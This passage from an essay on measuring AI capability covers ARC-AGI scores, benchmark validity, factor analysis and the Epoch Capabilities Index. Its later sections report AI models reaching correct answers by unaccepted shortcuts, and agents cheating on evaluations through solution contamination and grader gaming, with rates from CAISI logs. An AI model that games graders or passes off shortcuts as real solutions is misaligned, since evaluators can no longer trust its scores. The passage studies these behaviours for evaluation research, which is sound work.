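Vafa and colleagues then gave the model some examples of the force on a planet and trained it to predict the force elsewhere. If it had already learned something like Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough, but its predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions, and the program found a different formula for each of five groups of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they gave a simpler model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

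Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the model's data was encoded. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 arbitrary labels, so the model had to learn which positions were close together, which it did badly. Liu and colleagues gave their own models ordinary numbers instead. A model that could use the last 100 positions represented the shape of the orbit almost perfectly, much as Kepler described orbits as ellipses before anyone knew about gravity. It represented the force less well. A model that could use only the last two positions could not fit an ellipse to a long path, but it represented the force almost perfectly.

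The model that saw 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately, so an evaluator choosing between the two models by accuracy would have picked the one that relied less on the law of force.

These experiments show that a transformer can represent the force under the right conditions, but they don't show that it will use that representation in a new task. Liu and colleagues found the representation by examining the models' internal activity, and they had to know what to look for. The models were also small and trained only on orbits. A large language model was trained on thousands of textbooks that state Newton's law, so researchers need to test its performance in physics separately.

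### Skill and the ability to acquire it

The orbit model owed its excellent skill to an enormous number of examples. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argues that a skill like this reveals little about intelligence, because developers can get as much skill as they want from training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, so if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one is the one that becomes better at a wide range of unfamiliar tasks.

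Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 50 hands and the other after 50 million. They are equally skilled, but the first learned far more from each hand. The comparison would be unfair if developers had already trained the first system on an almost identical game, so Chollet's definition of intelligence accounts for prior knowledge as well as practice.

Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a strong human player must have learned, and we can infer an ability that would have served for learning other things. People wrongly made the same inference about chess programs, whose engineers had supplied the skill. Chollet concludes that no task demonstrates intelligence through skill alone, unless the task is itself to acquire new skills over a broad range. He also rejects the usual complaint about moving goalposts, because in his view the intelligence behind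 a chess program belonged to the people who built it.

The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) offers a mild objection, in which one speaker doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. A more practical objection is that someone who needs a contract translated has no reason to care how the system learned French. Efficiency matters when a system faces a task that nobody prepared it for, but developers with enough money can prepare a system for a great many tasks.

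### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet designed ARC-AGI-1 to fit his definition. It uses the kind of coloured-grid puzzle described in the previous section. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers should not help. The puzzles require only basic ideas, such as objects and symmetry. The official scores come from a private set of puzzles.

ARC remained difficult for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, the best competition entry reached 53.5% by training a model further during the test. Models that reason at length before answering then made rapid progress. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), OpenAI's o3 cost about $4,500 per puzzle, and a year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for under $12 per puzzle. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored above 96%.

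ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the original format but required more steps of reasoning. People took about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. The test stayed difficult for AI systems for about a year. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reported a score of 37.6% for the best commercial model in December 2025, and by March 2026 Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%.

ARC Prize does not think these gains came entirely from better reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer could get around the design. A model can repeatedly invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, few rules in the private set would be new to the model. ARC Prize believes something like this happened, intentionally or not. As evidence, it cites Gemini 3's reasoning. The test gives colours as numbers without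 explaining which is which, but the model correctly wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)".

The colour code shows that Gemini 3 was trained on plenty of ARC material, but not how many points this added to its score. GPT-5.2 kept most of its score when Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols, but training on the rules themselves would still help after that change. shash42 cites work suggesting that ARC-AGI-1 never really needed reasoning, because a system could treat the puzzles as a vision problem.

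ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 had partly changed from tests of learning into tests of skill, as Chollet uses those terms. Yet *ARC-AGI-3* also credits both tests with detecting the arrival of models that can reason, and links that progress to the success of AI coding tools. Both claims can be true if practice raised the scores of models that had also become better at reasoning.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the earlier format with small games on a grid, played without instructions. The player has at most seven kinds of action and must experiment to find out what they do, how the game works and what counts as winning. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also had programs play up to a million random moves to make sure that nobody could get past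 the introductory level by luck.

A system scores well if it needs few actions compared with people playing the same game for the first time. Counting actions penalizes blind search, which had worked quite well on an early version of the benchmark. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that learned nothing and only kept a map of the states it had reached and the actions it had not yet tried. It typically solved 30 of 52 levels, many more than the leading language models of the time.

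When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, and the leading AI systems scored below 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

### One model, two scores

The 100% score comes from ARC Prize, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The model got this score with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, and scored 70.3% with the standard harness.

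OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about this over an earlier model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI used its own software, which kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of cutting it off. The company argued that every benchmark tests the surrounding software as well as the model. ARC Prize replied that comparing companies fairly requires one standard setup.

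ARC Prize later decided to report both. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compresses long histories. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, took the test with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness adapted to OpenAI's models |
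|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning mattered a great deal with the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapted one. Even at the greatest reasoning effort, the model did far worse with the standard harness. Most of its difficulty there therefore seems to come from remembering what it has learned rather than from working out how a game behaves.

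The same is probably true of GPT-6.2 Astra. Its 100% score shows that it can learn every game in the set when it has a good memory. The model deserves most of the credit, because a harness that stores and compresses the model's history contains no information about the games. By contrast, the designers of the system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi had told the model the strategy. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% when it also had to decide for itself what to write down. A person with a notebook can usually do that, and ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should too.

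The higher figure is the better guide to what people could do with GPT-6.2 Astra, because its users can also have the better memory. The lower figure is the one to compare with other companies' models. Another of Mowshowitz's posts, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard harness, which is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score with the same harness. But a common harness may be unfair to a model whose developers trained it to rely on retained reasoning.

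The efficiency results are perhaps more surprising than the scores. ARC Prize, which designed the test, had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games they could solve. With the adapted harness and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. The human figures come from about 500 members of the public and, for each level, include only the people who finished it. Astra's efficiency contradicted the designers' prediction, and this is better evidence of an ability to learn than another high score on familiar puzzles would be.

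However, the score measures only what happens during the game. Chollet's definition also includes what a system knew beforehand, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar games the model had practised. The designers tried to make the private games unlike the public ones, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. The speed of the improvement may also be misleading, because *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the test as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Scores were therefore low at launch partly because the designers chose tasks that models at the time failed.

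ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not regard GPT-6 Astra as generally intelligent. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It had already said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

### Problems nobody had solved

An unsolved problem has no answer for a model to memorize. In 2026 AI systems solved several of the most famous ones in mathematics. Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. That proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room one needs to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional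 case the year before.

These proofs are correct, and they rule out a leaked answer completely, which no rebuilt test or live contest can quite do. The systems certainly drew on published methods, but so do human mathematicians. It is still uncertain how many problems the companies tried, how much search each success took, and how well the ability extends to other problems.

The number of attempts matters because companies announce successes. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on a single day in October 2026, according to Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. Hundreds of successes out of a thousand attempts would indicate a much broader ability than hundreds out of a hundred thousand. This is less of a problem with the seven Millennium Prize problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000, because the list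 is short and includes the problems that remain unsolved. In late November 2026, Yam News reported that several were still open, including the Hodge conjecture and P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

A fixed set of questions also shows how often a system fails. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult maths problems. The answers to these problems already exist, so they could in principle have leaked. Open problems rule out leaked answers, so the two kinds of evidence complement each other.

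It is harder to judge from outside how much a system relied on search. Suppose a system has a 0.1% chance of finding a valid proof each time it tries. If it makes 3,000 independent attempts, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one, and a proof-checker can discard the invalid attempts. The published proof would look the same as one from a system that succeeds every time. In mathematics, the low success rate hardly matters, except for the extra computing it requires. In a field without an automatic checker, somebody would have to look through 3,000 answers for a good one.

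Some of the year's results depended on search. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record for the "rank" of an elliptic curve, a measure of how rich its solutions are, from at least 29 to at least 32. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (*Quanta Magazine*, November 2026) reported that the searches used a technique Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006. More searching with a known method can break a record, but it is unlikely to solve a problem that has resisted every known method for decades.

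The successes now cover distant parts of mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis belongs to number theory, and local smoothing belongs to the analysis of waves. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that in December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major conjecture in topology. This range counts against the idea that AI can solve only one special type of problem. But the successes came from at least two companies' systems, with different amounts of human help, so they can't all be credited to a single model. All of the problems also had definite answers that a computer could check.

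### Solving and understanding

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao et al., September 2026) that companies harm the subject when they treat famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for what mathematicians really want, which is understanding.

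The proxy worked well for human mathematicians because nobody could settle a famous problem without understanding it deeply, and other people could usually learn something from the proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came out as computer code two months after the declaration, is a very clear example of what the medallists feared. Their argument resembles Chollet's point about chess.

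There is a good case that proofs of results such as the Riemann hypothesis and local smoothing are valuable even if nobody yet understands them. Mathematicians had proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and all of these now hold without that assumption. Local smoothing also settled other central questions. A correct proof gives people something to study, and a mathematician who knows that a statement is true can look for a simpler argument without the risk of working for years on something false.

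For an evaluator, the medallists' objection is more about the proofs' value to mathematics than about what they show of the systems. A system that can settle a question experts couldn't answer for more than a century is very good at solving problems, even if its proof enlightens no one. That doesn't establish whether the system understands the proof, but evaluators can partly test this by changing one of the theorem's assumptions and asking which steps fail, or by seeing whether the system can use its new method on a related problem that someone else has chosen.

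## Patterns across many systems and many tests

Besides testing a system further, researchers can judge what its success means by comparing the scores of many systems on many tests. If systems that do well on one maths test usually do well on others, a system's high score on one is evidence that it would do well on the rest.

People judge each other by such patterns. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on other kinds. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes how later researchers found the same pattern with many sets of tests and in many populations. They measure it by correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. If two tests correlate at 0.5, people who beat 98% of others on the first will typically beat about 84% on the second. We can therefore learn a lot about a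 person from one score if research has linked the test to other abilities. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues) mentions puzzle games on LinkedIn that tell players they are "smarter than 95% of CEOs" because they finished quickly, although nobody has established a link between finishing these games quickly and being smarter.

Machines need not follow the human pattern. Engineers built Deep Blue to play chess and do nothing else, which nobody could raise a child to do. AI models also show correlations, but these reflect how developers have made models so far, and a developer can break them by training a model for a single test. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that did well in their internal tests, so outsiders may not see a fair sample even of existing models.

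### Tests that should agree and tests that should differ

Two tests of the same ability should give similar results, which psychologists call convergent evidence. Tests of different abilities should agree less, which they call discriminant evidence. If a model's score on one set of maths problems predicts its score on a geography quiz as well as it predicts its score on another set of maths problems, the tests may be measuring something real, but there is no reason to call it mathematical ability.

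Kearns looked for both kinds of evidence in the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 types of question from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that language models once did poorly on. Scores on two types that involve looking up the properties of listed objects correlated at 0.93. The correlation was only 0.11 between scores on judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible and scores on working out who is telling the truth.

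Agreement between tests can mislead if the same shortcut works on all of them. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) found that scores on HellaSwag correlate with scores on WinoGrande and on ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. The paper links all three to common-sense reasoning. But all three are also multiple-choice tests, so a model that is good at noticing which option looks artificial might score higher on all of them. Agreement is stronger evidence when the tests differ in format and come from different makers.

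### Three accounts of what makes a test valid

Psychologists have disagreed for decades about what it takes for a test to measure an ability. The philosopher Timo Freiesleben compares three accounts in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that an ability gets its meaning from a network of relations to other abilities and to things people can observe. Reasoning ability, for example, should correlate strongly with working memory and only weakly with emotional intelligence. A reasoning test is valid if its scores fit this network.

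Samuel Messick and Michael Kane started with the conclusions people draw from a test score. For example, someone who chooses a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score has to justify each step from the score to that choice. Messick's account also covers the ethical consequences of using the test.

Denny Borsboom's account is the simplest and most demanding. He argues that a test measures reasoning only if reasoning exists in the test-taker and differences in reasoning cause differences in scores.

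Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account for language models. He thinks it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, as Borsboom's account requires. Researchers who study the internals of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge. Messick and Kane avoid this difficulty but give little help in deciding what reasoning is, and Kane accepted that abstract abilities usually need a network of the kind Cronbach and Meehl describe. Such networks are also easier to test on models than on people, because a model can take hundreds of tests without getting tired.

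The strongest reply is Borsboom's remark that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Scores could fit the network perfectly even if nothing resembling reasoning produced them. Freiesleben answers that a real common cause would produce correlations, so the scores must at least fit the network if there is such a cause. He also thinks that a good fit partly justifies describing models with words like "reasoning", even without a common cause.

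That is a fair defence of the vocabulary. But whether a system solved a particular puzzle by reasoning is a question about causes, and Borsboom is right about that. Changing the puzzle, as Pfungst did with Clever Hans, can bring evaluators closer to an answer than collecting more correlations.

Researchers also disagree about which network to use. Freiesleben would begin with the leading theory of human abilities, so that "reasoning" keeps roughly its ordinary meaning, and revise the theory if necessary. Kearns thinks that importing a whole theory from human psychology distorts it, and describes a 2024 attempt by the researchers Ilić and Gignac. They tried to sort model scores into the abilities that this theory distinguishes, but could not get an acceptable fit. The scores did fit a structure with one general factor and a single factor for reading, writing and specialized knowledge.

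When theory and scores conflict, either could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their makers are still learning how to validate them. This is sensible for now, but researchers who always blamed the benchmarks would never discover that a theory of human minds does not fit machines.

### What benchmark papers report

The review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues suggests that the tests deserve this suspicion. The researchers began with 46,114 conference papers, narrowed them down by keyword, with a language model and by hand, and had 29 experts assess the rest. They found that:

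- 78.2% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were of something whose meaning people dispute.
- 35.2% compared the benchmark with others that measure something similar, which is the least one needs for convergent evidence.
- 32.4% compared models with people.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

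At least 27% of the benchmarks took some of their questions from whatever source was easily available. This can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. For example, an exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on it will not predict how well the model handles awkward numbers.

These counts describe what papers report, and a benchmark can be valid even if its makers never argued that it was. Some of the judgements were difficult, and two experts assessing the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

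### One factor behind many scores

With dozens of tests there are hundreds of correlations, too many to interpret one at a time. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could account for all of them. The simplest version has only one:

score of model i on test j = λⱼgᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here g is the model's level on the factor, λ (the test's loading) is how strongly the test score depends on it, and ε is everything specific to that model on that test. If the scores are standardized, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. If both tests are about maths and their scores correlate at 0.85, the analyst may need a second factor that only maths tests share.

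Several large sets of scores contradict the assumption that each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability. *AI Cartography* (2026) calls this the naive assumption of many leaderboards and contrasts it with the one-factor model. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation in scores. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70%, though up to three were distinguishable from chance. The leading factor in human test scores typically explains 40–60%, according to Krakauer.

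Krakauer found that one factor explained 90% of the variation among 19 models, but this does not establish that models are more general than people. Krakauer points out that early models are bad at everything and later ones are good at everything. Mixing generations makes any two tests correlate. Developers also train their models on much the same text and work to improve the same well-known benchmarks.

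Krakauer then analysed each period separately, using four benchmarks. The leading factor explained 92% of the variation in scores among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when developers began to specialize in reasoning. This may mean that models are becoming less alike, but the later group contained only four models. The scores of four models can vary in at most three independent ways, so the leading factor would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random, and usually much more.

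A large factor might also have no single cause. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores will all correlate if each test draws on many small mental processes and the sets overlap between tests, even if no process is general. Psychologists still argue about whether human general intelligence is a cause of test scores or only a summary of them.

### How size can imitate a general ability

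Skills may correlate across language models for a reason that doesn't apply to people. Models with more parameters, the values that training adjusts, tend to do better at most things, so two skills can correlate even if being good at one doesn't help with the other.

Suppose there are four models at each of three sizes, with the following invented scores for translation and chess puzzles, in that order:

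| Parameters | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20, 10 | 20, 30 | 40, 10 | 40, 30 |
| 10 billion | 40, 30 | 40, 50 | 60, 30 | 60, 50 |
| 100 billion | 60, 50 | 60, 70 | 80, 50 | 80, 70 |

Among models of the same size, the better translators are on average exactly as good at chess as the worse ones, so the correlation within each row is 0. Across all 12 models, the correlation is 0.73 because both scores rise by 20 points from one row to the next.

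Suppose there are ten skills like these, each unrelated to the others among models of the same size. Factor analysis of the ten would find a single factor explaining 73% of the variation, close to the 75% found for the ten real benchmarks. So the 75% figure alone cannot show that the models share a general ability.

### Separating size from ability

Kearns tried to deal with this by putting size into the statistical model. Ordinary factor analysis allows for measurement error, such as a confusing instruction that lowers scores on one test, but ignores size. Researchers who predict performance from size have the opposite problem. One of their methods summarizes the scores in a way that leaves no room for the peculiarities of each test. Kearns's model has two levels:

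capability = w × log(size) + remainder

transformed score = loading × capability + error

There are several capabilities, each with its own w, and a test can depend on more than one. Transforming the scores accounts for guessing and for the S-shaped curve they follow as size increases, rising slowly near the bottom, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top.

The average correlation between scores on the 19 types of question was 0.64. Removing the part of each score that model size predicted reduced the average to 0.48. In the ordinary analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. In Kearns's model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first was most important for simple counting and parsing, the second for tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third for keeping track of many steps. Only the largest models did well on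 the third.

Kearns concludes that the single dominant factor was an illusion and stood for size. The results only partly support this. When Kearns transformed the scores but left size out, the three factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size included. The S-shaped curve therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Adding size did improve the two measures that balance fit against complexity, but it made the measures of fit alone slightly worse.

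A correlation of 0.48 is still substantial. It might come from a general ability, or from other things that improve a model's performance on many tasks, such as more or better training data. Removing the effect of size may also remove some real ability. If larger models are better at translation and chess because they are better at learning in general, the scores could look exactly like those in the invented table. Correlations alone cannot distinguish that from two separate skills that both happen to grow with size.

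Kearns also tested how well each method predicts scores on a type of question left out of the main analysis, fitting it to the scores of the weakest 80% of models and predicting those of the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 3.56 using size alone, 1.47 using the existing method based on other test scores, and 1.16 using the new method. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single type of question. But both did much better than size alone, so a model's other scores contain useful information that its size does not.

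### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organization Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a common scale. Few models have scores on all 41, so the index relies on overlaps. If one model has scores on tests A and B and another has scores on B and C, their results on B link A and C.

The method comes from educational testing, where students often sit different exams. Each model m has a capability C and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, which together determine the expected score:

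expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% after correcting for guessing. A model far below that difficulty should score near 0%, and one far above it near 100%. The scale's fixed points are Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 (medium reasoning effort) at 150, according to the LessWrong post *a four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index with human*.

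The index can compare models from different years even after the older tests have become too easy for them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper the index is based on, also uses the scale to forecast capabilities and detect sudden accelerations. But combining benchmarks does not fix their flaws. Epoch AI's list of included benchmarks contains HellaSwag, WinoGrande and GSM8K, with scores that the developers reported themselves.

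Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as a thermometer does. Scores can usually rank models, but a rise from 130 to 150 need not be as large an improvement as a rise from 150 to 170.

Epoch AI itself calls it over-simplified to assume that one number can capture a model's capabilities. Figures from OpenAI seem to show how uneven those capabilities are. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, between 1 August and 18 October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running and serving models.

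This gap matters to anyone deciding which jobs to hand over, but it is compatible with a single scale, because serving code may be harder than monitoring. With a slope of 1, the formula gives 79% if the agents' capability is 1.3 units above the difficulty of monitoring, and 25% if it is 1.1 units below the difficulty of serving code. The researchers also chose which tasks to hand over, and may have kept the hardest monitoring jobs for themselves.

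A single scale fails when different tasks are harder for different test-takers. If one system is better at monitoring and another at serving code, one number per system can't describe their abilities, unless the differences are due to chance. People and AI systems often differ in this way. The leading models at first failed at ARC-AGI-3, which people could solve, although the models knew far more science than most people. The LessWrong post cites this kind of mismatch as a reason to replace the single scale with four. It also cites an Epoch AI analysis, "Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness", as a sign that one dimension is too few even for comparing AI models with each other.

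### What a common factor can predict

A common factor helps predict how a model will do on tests it has not taken, as long as its developers made it in much the same way as the models already studied. The invented scores show that this works even without a shared ability. The pattern across all 12 models predicts a chess score of about 62 for a model that scored 80 in translation. The two models that scored 80 in translation average 60 in chess.

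Suppose a developer then trains the smallest version of Model A on nothing but translation until it also scores 80. The pattern still predicts 62 for chess, but the model will probably score about 10, as it did before. You can't tell this from the translation score alone, but anyone who knew how the developer had trained the model would expect the low chess score, and a single chess test would confirm it.

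The same limit applies to a famous solved task. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, high scores on many unrelated tests could raise the starting probability that a system has the general ability from 10% to perhaps 50%. Success on the task would then raise it to 91% instead of 53%. But we can't tell from the correlations between test scores whether the task needed the ability, or how often a system without it would succeed. If a shortcut could solve the task, a system with excellent scores everywhere else may still have used it.

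## Reading how the answer was reached

Evaluators can often check which method a system used, which the score alone does not show. The test harness usually keeps a log of the model's instructions, its written reasoning, the commands it ran and their results. Evaluators can use this log to tell apart solutions that earn the same score.

Suppose a test gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to make it. One system derives the answer the way the test's author intended. Another estimates the size of the primes and tries the numbers nearby. A third finds the answer on a website. All three get full marks. The first has shown the ability the author wanted to test. The second has solved the problem, perhaps by a method that works on fewer problems, and the third has not solved it.

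### Right answers from wrong methods

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that took the second route on this problem. It estimated that the primes must be near 200,162, tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200, and multiplied primes together until the product matched. The paper counts this as "solution hacking", which it defines as reaching a correct answer but replacing an essential step with a strategy that experts would not accept as using the ability being tested. An unusual method is a hack only if it replaces the step that the problem is meant to test and leaves the answer without proper support.

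They sorted the wrong methods they found into five kinds and a remainder:

| Wrong method | Maths | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching numerically for an answer instead of deriving it | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| Enumerating candidates, often stopping at the first that fits | 7% | 1% | 4% |
| Guessing a pattern from a few cases | 8% | 2% | 1% |
| Guessing or recalling a formula | 44% | 66% | 19% |
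| Guessing or recalling an answer | 25% | 12% | 60% |
| Other, such as solving a simpler problem instead | 7% | 19% | 15% |

Guessing and memory were much more common than search. The shares are rough because an early version of the judging system agreed with experts less than half the time about which kind of wrong method was used.

Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) judged the solutions by majority vote, without seeing the official answers. No model judged its own work. To check the judges, Ren and colleagues asked 21 experts with PhDs to label 300 solutions. The judges agreed with the experts about 75% of the time. They missed 39% of the wrong methods and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Only one expert labelled each solution, so we don't know how often two experts would have agreed.

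The judges flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam. Many of the competition problems came from Olympiads, and the makers of Humanity's Last Exam had screened its questions against leading models. Part of the rise comes from the choice of models, because weaker models took only the harder tests. For the strongest version in each model family, the judges flagged 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

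These percentages cover all solutions, including those with wrong answers. The share of *correct* answers that came from a wrong method matters more for interpreting a score. On the competition and exam problems together, it varied widely:

| Model | Correct answers | Share of these flagged | Correct by an accepted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
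| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 gave the most correct answers but ranks third when only answers reached by accepted methods count. The top three are so close that the judges' mistakes could change their order, and newer models have replaced most of those tested.

Ren and colleagues regard all their rates as underestimates because the judges missed more wrong methods than they falsely reported. That was true of the 300 labelled solutions, but these included an unusually large share of suspicious ones. In a set with few wrong methods, false reports could outnumber misses. However, when Ren and colleagues corrected an earlier judge's results for how they had chosen the sample, the estimates still rose. In maths, the rate for three leading models went from about 31% to 37%.

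### When searching is a fault

Ren and colleagues' paper uses the six primes as its main example of a wrong method, but they are a poor example. Every whole number has only one factorization into primes, so once the model's search found six primes that multiply to the right number, no other answer was possible and the search had proved its result. With a computer, the same search would also work on much longer numbers.

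Their other examples are more convincing. Asked to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal, a model recalled thallium sulphate and confirmed that it fitted. It never calculated the percentages for two obvious alternatives, which are 77% and 87%. Another model had to find the longest possible tour of 1,038 points on a circle. It asserted a formula, checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and used it for 1,038. Formulas that fit small cases can easily be wrong for larger ones. If you join every pair of points on a circle with straight lines, two, three, four and five points give at most 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six points give at most 31, not 32.

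These cases differ from the primes in whether the check settles the answer. Ren and colleagues make nearly the same distinction when they accept trial and error that covers every possibility. They also accept a numerical calculation that confirms a result the model has already derived.

What the evaluator wants to conclude also matters. Engineers routinely solve equations by numerical search, and a model that does so competently has a useful skill. But its success is weak evidence that it could handle a problem whose answer nobody can easily check. Test makers can influence which methods work. The judges flagged 42% of solutions to the maths questions in Humanity's Last Exam but only 16% on a difficult physics test called PHYBench. Ren and colleagues suggest that the formulas PHYBench asks for are harder to guess and check than whole numbers.

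A model that uses a wrong method may still be able to use a right one. In another experiment, three models were told not to take shortcuts and were allowed to decline problems. Under the strictest instructions, correct answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while correct answers reached by an accepted method fell from 34.7% to 31.3%. Answers reached by wrong methods therefore made up a little over half of the drop in correct answers. The models declined 22.5% of the problems, including some physics problems they could otherwise have solved properly.

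On competition maths, however, one of the milder instructions raised the share of problems that models solved by an accepted method from 51.9% to 56.2%. It required them to prove that no other answer was possible. The models had apparently been guessing some answers that they could have derived.

### Cheating on tests of agents

Cheating means getting a passing score in a way that the task's rules forbid or its designers did not intend. It has become a bigger problem as evaluators test agents, which use tools over many steps and so have more chances to cheat.

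The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, searched its old test logs for cheating in 2025. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, distinguish two kinds. In solution contamination, the model gets hold of information that gives the answer away. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing what the task asks. They report how often each kind led to a pass:

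| Test | What the agent has to do | Kind of cheating | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve security puzzles from past contests | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real faults in open-source software | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real faults in open-source software | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Exploit a known weakness in software | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

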